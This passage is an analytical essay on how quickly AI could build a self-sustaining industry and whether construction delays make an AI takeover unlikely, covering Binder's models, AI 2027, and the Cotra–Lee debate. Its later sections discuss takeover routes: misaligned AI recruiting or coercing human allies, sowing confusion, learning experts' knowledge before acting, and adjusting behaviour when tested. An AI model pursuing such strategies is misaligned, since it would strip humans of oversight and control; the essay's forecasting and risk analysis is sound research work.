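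This faster estimate depends more on the records. For his AGI case, Binder removes all the time regulation takes and sets construction times at the fastest anyone has demonstrated, assuming prefabrication and robot crews that never stop. He keeps some physical minimums, such as the time concrete needs to harden. In effect, he treats the record for each kind of structure as the normal time for every structure of that kind.

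Assuming that record speeds can be repeated and combined across a whole industrial base is a much stronger assumption than the one-year builds behind the first estimate. Each record may reflect luck or first claim on scarce inputs, as well as a good method. Binder might answer that humans set today's records and robots could beat them, which is possible. But the argument would then rest on what robots could do, and the records would no longer provide much support for it.

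### The first doubling takes longer

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. The present American economy is far from that mix. It produces plenty of consumer goods and services but few machine tools, so it would have to expand its machine makers before it could expand everything else quickly.

Binder modelled this transition with a simpler set of 71 industries. He imagined a planner who had fully capable robots from the first day, kept people's consumption at its present level, and directed the rest of output to whatever sped up growth most. He measured progress by electricity and other utilities, because every industry needs energy and power stations need a lot of capital.

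With plants running around the clock and no construction lags, utilities output doubles in 2.4 years. With lags that Binder considers realistic, averaging perhaps four to six months across all capital, the first doubling takes about four years, and he expects the next to take about two.

| Average lag for all capital | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 years | 1.4 more years |
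| 6 months | 4.1 years | 1.9 more years |
| 1 year | 5.6 years | 2.2 more years |

Construction speed matters far more for the first doubling than in the long run. A one-year construction lag adds 3.2 years to the first doubling, but only about half a year to each doubling in the one-good equation. This is probably because the economy has to go through several rounds of building before it can double its power supply. Machine makers expand first, then the industries that buy their machines, and each round has to wait for the one before. Once every industry is growing together, the rounds overlap and the wait matters less.

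Fast construction could therefore save years at the start of an industrial expansion, but only weeks per doubling later. Record pace would also be hardest to achieve at the start, which counts against the fast-buildout view. Binder accepts that early lags may be longer while builders are learning to automate construction. He also thinks the economy may already have shifted towards automation by the time AGI arrives, which would shorten the transition.

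### If some facilities are late

Binder gives each kind of capital a fixed lag, which every facility meets from the first day. Real construction times vary widely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls xAI's 122-day build astonishing and says one to two years is more typical for a data centre. It estimates one to three years for the largest sites, and Meta's planned Hyperion site is expected to take four or five years.

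Variation in the lag does not by itself slow growth. If half of all plants in the one-good economy with *r* = 0.79 have a lag of three months and the other half 21 months, the average lag is still a year. But the doubling time falls slightly, from 1.43 years to 1.36, because the three-month plants start reproducing sooner.

Growth slows when plants depend on each other. Suppose plants come in groups of five, and none of the five is useful until all of them are open. If each has an even chance of being fast, only one group in 32 avoids the longer lag. The doubling time rises to 1.73 years, even though no plant takes longer to build. Binder's lags cover construction, transport and installation, but not this extra wait for the slowest plant.

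Even so, 1.73 years is only a little over half the time American industry took to double its output during the war.

### If inputs run short

When every industry grows at the same rate, inputs arrive in the right proportions. Customers don't have to queue for transformers, for example, because transformer makers have expanded along with them. Binder applies this reasoning explicitly in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. A large transformer takes about three months to make, but customers can wait years for one. He counts only the three months, since the rest of the wait is time spent in the queue.

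Leaving out time spent in a queue is correct for steady growth, because a queue doesn't use up steel or machines and would disappear if suppliers had enough capacity. But it also means that Binder's growth rates omit the main problem with building many facilities at once, which is waiting for suppliers. If ten power plants each take six months to build, the last one can still open in month 30 because its construction had to wait.

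His transition model includes shortages of capacity, because an industry can't produce more than its existing plants allow, but it leaves out the waste that shortages cause. The model's planner never orders too early or hoards steel, while people did both in 1942. AI might plan better than they did, but companies with rival AI systems would still have reasons to hoard.

Even with 71 industries, the categories can also be too broad to show a shortage of one component. Precision gearboxes limited robot production in Denain and Rivière's study, but they are a tiny part of the machinery industry, so an average for all machinery would not reveal the shortage.

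### If ramp-up is slow

The rule that the average lag is half the build time applies only to construction. During ramp-up the whole plant has been paid for but produces below capacity, so the delay counts in full. Suppose a factory takes six months to build and then needs nine months before it makes anything. Its average lag is 3 + 9 = 12 months, the same as for a factory that takes two years to build and works from the day it is finished.

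For the building at Willow Run, the average lag was nearly 14 months, even if production is counted as starting with the first bomber. Construction accounted for about three of those months, so faster building could have shortened the lag very little.

In his first estimate, Binder allows only a month to transport, install and commission equipment. The third part of the series adds separate start-up lags for 19 industries, including metals, chemicals and chip fabs. Binder then assumes that AGI would cut these lags to roughly a third.

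That could be difficult for chips. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by someone who works on increasing the share of usable chips, accepts that AI could make engineers' work 100 to 1,000 times faster and factory planning ten times faster. But it argues that a new fab still has to run real wafers through production to find its faults, and better analysis doesn't make the wafers move faster. That analysis could reduce the number of wafers needed, however, so a cut to a third is not absurd.

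### The argument over chips

A commenter on Binder's first post thought that doubling production of the most advanced chips might be the main bottleneck to doubling physical capital. The commenter thought doubling chip production every year with current technology could be tricky, but still expected fairly fast growth overall.

Binder, posting as djbinder, answered that chips are a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, even under pessimistic assumptions about their cost. He argued that longer lead times need not slow growth, because the economy could compensate by producing more in that sector.

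The one-good equation shows why this could work. Suppose an economy grows at 0.59 a year, and chip plants make up 1% of its capital and have an average lag of three years. Builders have to start enough plants to supply the economy three years later, when it will be e^(0.59 × 3) ≈ 5.9 times as large. Counting unfinished plants, the chip industry ties up nearly six times as much capital as it would without the lag. Because chip plants would otherwise be only 1% of capital, this raises the economy's total need for capital by only about 5%.

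But a planner can only start three years early if the need is known three years ahead. When the expansion began, no chip plants would be half-finished unless companies had already been building for a boom. The commenter replied that everything depends on whether huge spending can make up for long lead times in a very complex industry, and suggested that the bottleneck might appear after the fourth doubling instead of the first.

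Binder acknowledged that his transition model might miss a chip shortage hidden within a larger sector, but he doubted that chips would be a bottleneck. His estimate also depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. At his central figure, one server with eight processors replaces more than a hundred workers. He accepted that growth could slow considerably if AI needed 1,000 times as much computing, though he expected costs to fall quickly.

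In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt estimated that shortages of skilled people would probably cap the total computing capacity chipmakers could produce by 2034, though they still thought a large expansion was plausible. If AGI could replace the missing specialists, that limit would weaken. This would support Binder's case, but it wouldn't shorten the months Zeiss needs to machine a mirror.

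Binder's argument seems stronger for long-run growth, and the commenter's for the first few years. A small industry can delay a large one for a while, as butadiene did for synthetic rubber, but a small industry is also cheaper to expand many times over. Chips would be a lasting obstacle only if some step in making them couldn't be expanded even at a very high price.

### Forethought's three stages

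*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, covers a period that Binder skips, when AI directs human workers because robots aren't good enough yet. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this first stage could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Autonomous robot factories would then copy themselves about once a year, and eventually tiny machines might do so in days or weeks.

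The first stage depends most on evidence like the construction records, because it uses human crews and mostly ordinary equipment. The records suggest that better management could save a lot of time, but a tenfold rise in a few years would be far beyond what the war economy achieved. A tenfold increase would take over ten years at the wartime pace of American industry as a whole. Only munitions production grew much faster, and it did so by taking resources from other industries.

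AI planners could avoid many of the mistakes human planners made in the war effort, but they would still have to find enough electricians. A tenfold increase in the output of a few favoured industries looks much more plausible than a tenfold increase overall.

Binder cites Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of yearly doubling in the second stage as one of several in line with his own. Construction lags have a modest effect on doubling times of about a year, so record builds matter less to this stage than to the first. The third stage relies on analogies with living things and on how costs fall with experience, so construction records have almost no bearing on it.

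### AI 2027

Wartime conversion plays a larger role in AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI systems become superhuman researchers within a few years. Its appendix on how fast a robot economy could double starts with the Second World War, when countries turned car factories into aircraft and tank factories. Superintelligent AI would direct a similar but faster conversion to factories that make robots, which would help build better factories.

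Converting existing factories avoids much of the construction time, as it did at Ford's Louisville factory, so it is a sensible way to start. But the first robots built on a converted line would still need gearboxes and sensors from suppliers that hadn't expanded yet. Once companies had converted the suitable factories, growth would depend on new construction.

The appendix uses several comparisons for the long-run doubling time. The human economy doubles about every 20 years. A car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, which suggests a robot economy might reproduce itself in under a year. Some plants and insects double in weeks, and bacteria in hours.

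The comparison with a car factory is weaker than Binder's calculation, though the two give similar answers. It treats a tonne of cars as equivalent to a tonne of car factory, and it leaves out the steelworks, power stations and mines behind both, which Binder's tables include. The biological examples show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but bacteria don't have to make machinery such as turbines.

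In the scenario, 300,000 copies of an AI model are running in September 2027, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. They speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold because they don't have enough computing power for their experiments. Robot factories would face the same kind of limit, since even a large number of brilliant planners would have to share the machine tools that existed when they started.

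## What takeover skeptics conclude from slow construction

In Binder's model, the power supply takes about four years to double even though the planner has fully capable robots from the first day. A takeover skeptic can turn delays like this into an argument:

1. To take over, AI systems would need an industrial base that runs without people.
2. That base would need many new facilities, many of which depend on each other.
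3. Builders couldn't put them all up at anything near record pace.
4. The delay would give people time to notice and respond.

Few skeptics defend all four premises. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, and the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder mainly argue for the second and third. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect institutions to cause delay as well, and think this gives people many chances to step in.

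### Three different conclusions

People often run together three conclusions that need different premises.

| Conclusion | Premises needed | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A buildout takes years | 2 and 3 | Ordinary build times and shortages add up to years |
| A takeover takes years | 1, 2 and 3 | The buildout isn't already well under way |
| A takeover is unlikely | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | People use the time, and their response works |

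The first conclusion can be true when the other two are false. If AI systems could seize control using existing factories, a ten-year buildout would come afterwards. The second doesn't imply the third either, because a takeover could take ten years and still succeed. A takeover could also be unlikely for reasons unrelated to factories, for example if developers find reliable ways to control AI systems.

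The evidence on shortages and dependent plants supports the first conclusion fairly well. To reach either of the other conclusions, a skeptic also needs the first premise, which has little to do with construction.

### Would a takeover need its own industry?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, described such an industrial base in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She defined a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips, and eventually find substitutes for materials that ran out.

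Cotra points out that AI systems would need to reach this stage before killing everyone, or they would shut themselves down too. For human extinction, then, the first premise is close to true. (An AI that didn't care about its own survival wouldn't have to wait.)

The premise is much weaker for other kinds of takeover. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control and keep it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, defines takeover without mentioning industry. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes his description of a situation in which AI systems "call the shots", as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would have as little hope as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

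A skeptic can reply that an AI that needs people is vulnerable to them, since power station staff can walk out and a data centre can't run without power. But rulers have always depended on other people's work. Kings relied on farmers for food, and farmers could rarely use this to remove them, because a few farmers refusing to work made little difference and organising all of them was hard.

AI systems might make organising even harder. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's argument that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble.

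The comparison with kings is weakened by the fact that kings had soldiers. An AI without armed robots would need people to enforce its orders, and whether it could recruit them is disputed. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor predicting that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, disagrees in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He argues that persuasion is an ordinary skill, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the most charismatic humans had reached its limit. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI might still recruit people by paying them well, since it wouldn't have to persuade them to act against their interests.

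### Lee and Cotra on when AI could do without people

In a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, titled *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagreed widely about when AI will become self-sufficient.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | More than 50% | Not plausible |
| Chance within 20 years | Not given | Less than 10% |
| Median | Less than 10 years | 50 years |
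| Chance of never | Not given | 10–20% |

In her newsletter Cotra also thought it might happen within five years.

Lee's main reason is that physical products spread more slowly than people expect. Six years earlier, he had visited George Mason University to see Starship's wheeled robots, which deliver lunch along pavements. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, although as far as he knows they needed no technical breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, the need for human helpers and thin profits slowed their spread.

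A robot that could replace human workers would be much harder to make than a box on wheels. Lee doubts that the hands of current humanoid robots come close to human hands, which have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. Even after a prototype has every necessary ability, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

Cotra thinks poor control software holds robots back more than poor bodies do. Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, so better AI would have bodies to operate as soon as it arrived. She asked Lee whether people should extrapolate the trend if production of good enough robots were doubling every year. He agreed that manufacturing growth becomes fairly predictable once it starts.

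Their disagreement about manufacturing turns out to be smaller than their dates suggest. Start from the 16,000 humanoid robots that Denain and Rivière counted for 2025 and suppose that none wears out. The total number ever made would pass Lee's two thresholds in these years:

| Growth in yearly output | 100 million robots | 1 billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 2037 | 2040 |
| Triples every year | 2033 | 2035 |

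Yearly doubling takes 12 to 15 years, which is within Lee's range of 10 to 20. Yearly tripling would finish before Cotra's ten-year date, but it would require nearly 4 million robots in 2030. That is somewhat more than Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable in a surge, but less than they consider plausible. Much of the gap between Cotra and Lee therefore comes from when they start counting. If today's robots count as the prototype, Lee's 10 to 20 years have already begun. Lee thinks they don't count, and he can't say when a robot that does will appear.

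Repair could matter as much as output. Lee imagines a robot that has to return to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. If every robot lasted only a week and nobody could repair it, keeping 100 million in service would take 5.2 billion new ones a year. Keeping 1,000 in service would take 52,000, about three times the output of 2025. Lee accepts that an AI that needed only 1,000 robots could manage with ones that wear out this quickly, so much depends on how many it needs.

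Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone than full self-sufficiency, in which a thousand unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces so that AI can direct their work. Lee thought something like this would be possible a decade or more earlier, but with tens of millions of people. Cotra explained that she was imagining millions of robots, with only a few thousand people doing the remaining tasks. Lee still thought that was far too few people, because the tasks robots can't do are spread all over the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, somebody has to be at that mine.

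His estimate may be too high for an AI economy, which could stop making most of what the present economy makes for people. But it would still need chips, which have one of the most complicated supply chains. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and she would like someone to map the whole chain and track the number as it falls. Once it reached thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough for a takeover.

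Lee also raised tacit knowledge, know-how that nobody has written down. He asked Cotra to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things like which settings keep a particular machine from failing.

Cotra answered that AI companies would have trained their systems on this knowledge beforehand, because automating the work would be profitable. She added that more intelligent systems could learn unfamiliar jobs from textbooks and by trial and error, though they would do them badly at first. Lee was less sure that automation would be profitable, because he suspected that the routine jobs in fabs were already automated and that the remaining workers were there to deal with faults.

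Lee's thought experiment is too harsh as a model of automation, because the experts would still be at work while AI systems learned from them. His scenario is more like France starting to build a reactor after a 16-year gap, while Cotra's is closer to a wartime shipyard that never closed. Lee's experiment is a better model of a sudden takeover that killed or drove away the experts, which an AI with long-term plans would have a strong reason to avoid until it had learned what they knew.

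Lee and Cotra both named evidence that would change their minds. Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if the number of humanoid robots rose quickly, even if they weren't very good, because people could redesign machines to suit the robots' clumsy hands. Cotra would expect it later if general-purpose robotics stagnated or if automation didn't spread through the AI supply chain.

### Scaling every component at once

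Hossenfelder made a similar case in *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (Nautilus, 2024). She was answering Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who had predicted 100-gigawatt computing clusters by 2030 and robot factories that would copy themselves across the Nevada desert. She agreed that AI would soon outsmart humans and improve its own algorithms, but she rejected the idea that rapid physical change would follow.

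She objects that nobody can scale up one advanced product without scaling up all its components. Robots would build the robot factories from materials mined by other robots, but those robots would have to come from a robot factory too. Expansion on this scale would mean changing the whole world economy, and anything people have to do is slow. She notes that the physics laboratory CERN spent $20 million and several years just planning its next collider. She concludes that a robot workforce would take "decades at best".

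The point about components is right, and the shortage of precision gearboxes is a good example. Aschenbrenner's 100-gigawatt cluster also looks far off. Colossus 2 had a little over one gigawatt of total power in mid-2026, so reaching 100 gigawatts by 2030 would require a cluster about 75 times as large.

But the objection supports a delay of years better than one of decades. The circular dependence between robots and factories would prevent growth only if neither existed yet. Human workers and ordinary machines can make the first robots, as they already do. Binder's model also includes the components, at least as broad categories, and still gives a first doubling in years rather than decades. Hossenfelder's estimate of decades must therefore rest on her other claim, that it will take a long time for robots to become capable and for people to approve and organise the work.

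She supports that claim by listing failed predictions of human-level AI by Herbert Simon in 1960, Marvin Minsky in the 1970s and Vernor Vinge in 1993. She chose these predictions because they failed, so the list has the same selection bias as a list of record builds.

People who worry about takeover can answer the second premise in two ways. The first is that AI systems could start by converting existing factories, as they do in AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that superintelligent systems could create a robot economy this way in months. Alexander notes that in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all American car companies combined, excluding Tesla, and could have bought Ford. Buying Ford would provide buildings but not the gearboxes that robots need, so "months" seems too fast for a whole economy.

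The other is a technology that needs few factories. In the debate with Lee, Cotra suggested that superintelligent systems might direct people and robots in biology laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Robot production and building speed would then matter little.

Almost nobody has tried to estimate how hard this would be. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought carefully about how capable AI might become but not about how difficult particular inventions are. It suggests choosing one technology, specifying the number of AI workers and the equipment they control, and estimating how long they would need. Epoch AI could find only one public example, Binder's design for a solar power system that could double in weeks, which is not a takeover technology.

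Skeptics therefore can't use construction times to rule this route out, because those times come from factories the route wouldn't use. People who fear the route can't point to a worked-out design for it either. For now, the possibility of this route is a reason to be less confident in the second premise, though it is hard to say how much less.

### Delay from institutions

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They divide the process into four stages: inventing new methods, turning them into products, getting people to use those products, and changing organisations and laws to suit them. Each stage depends on the one before, but the early stages also need lessons from the later ones. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars had to learn on real roads,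 where mistakes can injure people, and that took more than two decades.

A later guide to AI as Normal Technology adds that many limits lie outside the AI system, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. Better software alone wouldn't change that, because the obstacles are institutional.

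If the skeptics are right, construction times understate the delay. A robot factory needs permits, insurance, customers and trained managers as well as a building and machines, and a record build usually had most of these arranged in advance. Yet the slowest institutions may not matter much for takeover. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive users set the pace, and that the important ones are AI companies, governments and armed forces. xAI, which ran its turbines without air permits, is an example of an aggressive user. The reply concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they require building robots and refitting factories, but doesn't consider these barriers insurmountable.

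Cotra is more optimistic about speed. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough. Two years would be very quick for building new plants, since an average fab alone takes nearly that long. The timeline is more believable for automating existing plants, and she expects that companies would already have automated much of the supply chain with earlier systems by the time AI was that capable.

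In a later joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI able to learn, adapt and act on its own as well as the best humans would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within a decade. They don't expect this to happen, because they think such a system would have to learn from long experience in the real world, but they accept that their view will have failed if it does.

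Slow diffusion is mostly not their reason for thinking a takeover unlikely, though people sometimes cite their work as if it were. According to the guide, their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and a reader can accept one without the other. On safety, they argue mainly that people can keep AI under control even if its goals are wrong, using methods such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs, and that doing so doesn't look especially hard. A skeptic who relies on them for the third conclusion needs that argument, and evidence about factories does little to support it.

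### Would people use the time?

If the first three premises are true and a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with ours) needs ten years to build its industry, it couldn't easily hide the work. Robot factories are large and need parts from many companies, and researchers already track data centres by satellite.

Advanced chipmaking depends on ASML and Zeiss, which slows builders down but would also help anyone trying to stop them. A few governments could therefore halt the growth of chipmaking without finding every data centre. American export controls already hold back Huawei in much this way. This is probably the best argument for the fourth premise.

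People would notice a lot of new factories, however, and might be delighted. Alexander points out that an AI with good intentions would also want to automate the economy quickly, to cure diseases and make everyone richer. A misaligned AI would want the same factories so that it could later do without humans. The two buildouts could look identical for most of the ten years.

He expects people to supply whatever the AI asked for. Investors would want a share of the profits, and governments would fear falling behind. He gives the example of a choice between growing at 25% and 50% a year while China is also close to superintelligence. After five years, the faster of two initially equal economies would be about two and a half times as large. Under that pressure a government might treat a warning sign as a problem to fix along the way. (Alexander is unsure about the pace. AI 2027 assumes that superintelligence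 could do in one year what wartime officials did in three, and he admits to being skeptical.)

To respond in time, then, people would need evidence about the AI's goals, which is harder to get than satellite pictures. Christiano said in a Toronto talk that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI 2027 team agree in a joint statement that AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss. Ten more years of research might solve this, which is a benefit of delay, but slow construction doesn't guarantee it.

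People would also lose bargaining power as the buildout went on. The computer scientist David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because the states needed them. Workers could stop almost everything by staying at home in the first year of a buildout, but might be able to stop almost nothing by the last. The early years of a ten-year delay would therefore be the best time to act, and waiting for clear proof would use them up.

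Narayanan and Kapoor would object that this treats people as passive. They emphasise that individuals, companies and governments have many opportunities to decide how to deploy AI. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, describe preparation for catastrophic risks as unfinished but on track. The fourth premise may well be true if governments decide early which tasks they will never hand over to AI, but it looks weak if they plan to wait until the factories are running.

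### Christiano's three years

In November 2026 Christiano began a series of public lectures in Toronto by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and that he hoped governments would slow it down. In an interview the following week (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the current path.

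These dates are much earlier than most estimates of when AI could have its own industry.

| Event | Estimated date or duration |
|---|---|
| Takeover, in Christiano's high-risk period | By late 2029 |
| An average fab started in December 2026 begins production | Late 2028 |
| Companies can make 1.5–3 million humanoid robots a year (Denain and Rivière) | End of 2030, if demand surges |
| The power supply doubles for the first time (Binder) | About four years after fully capable robots arrive |
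| Self-sufficient AI is more likely than not (Cotra) | 2036 |
| Self-sufficient AI (Lee's median) | Around 2076 |

Even if fully capable robots had arrived in December 2026, Binder's first doubling would end about a year after Christiano's three years. But the two sets of estimates contradict each other only if a takeover needs the buildout.

A little arithmetic shows what someone who accepts both has to believe. Let *T* be the probability of a takeover by some date, and *S* the probability of self-sufficient AI by the same date. Then

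P(takeover without self-sufficiency) ≥ *T* − *S*.

Using Christiano's even odds, *T* is about 50% by late 2029. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency at less than 10% even over 20 years. Anyone who accepted both estimates and expected development to continue at full speed would have to see at least a 40% chance that AI systems take control within three years while they still need people or some technology that replaces ordinary industry.

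For that to happen, AI would first have to become far more capable than people while the physical economy stayed much as it is. Cotra expects roughly this order. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she distinguishes automating AI research from automating AI production, which includes chips, fabs and power plants. She expects AI to automate research first, perhaps within about five years, and production to follow as companies install the AI and make enough robots for it to operate. Slow construction would lengthen the period between the two, when AI systems would be much better than people at planning but still rely on them for physical work.

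The AI systems would then need to gain control during that period, through existing weapons, computer networks and human allies, or through some invention that needed few factories. Unless that invention also replaced ordinary industry, they would have to keep people working afterwards. Threats, wages or confusion about who was in charge might achieve this, but it isn't guaranteed, and skeptics should challenge Christiano most on this point. Patel quotes Christiano's view that humanity would find it hard to recover. But if Lee is right about robots, the AI systems would depend for decades on people who could still switch off the power, and recovery might be easier than Christiano fears.
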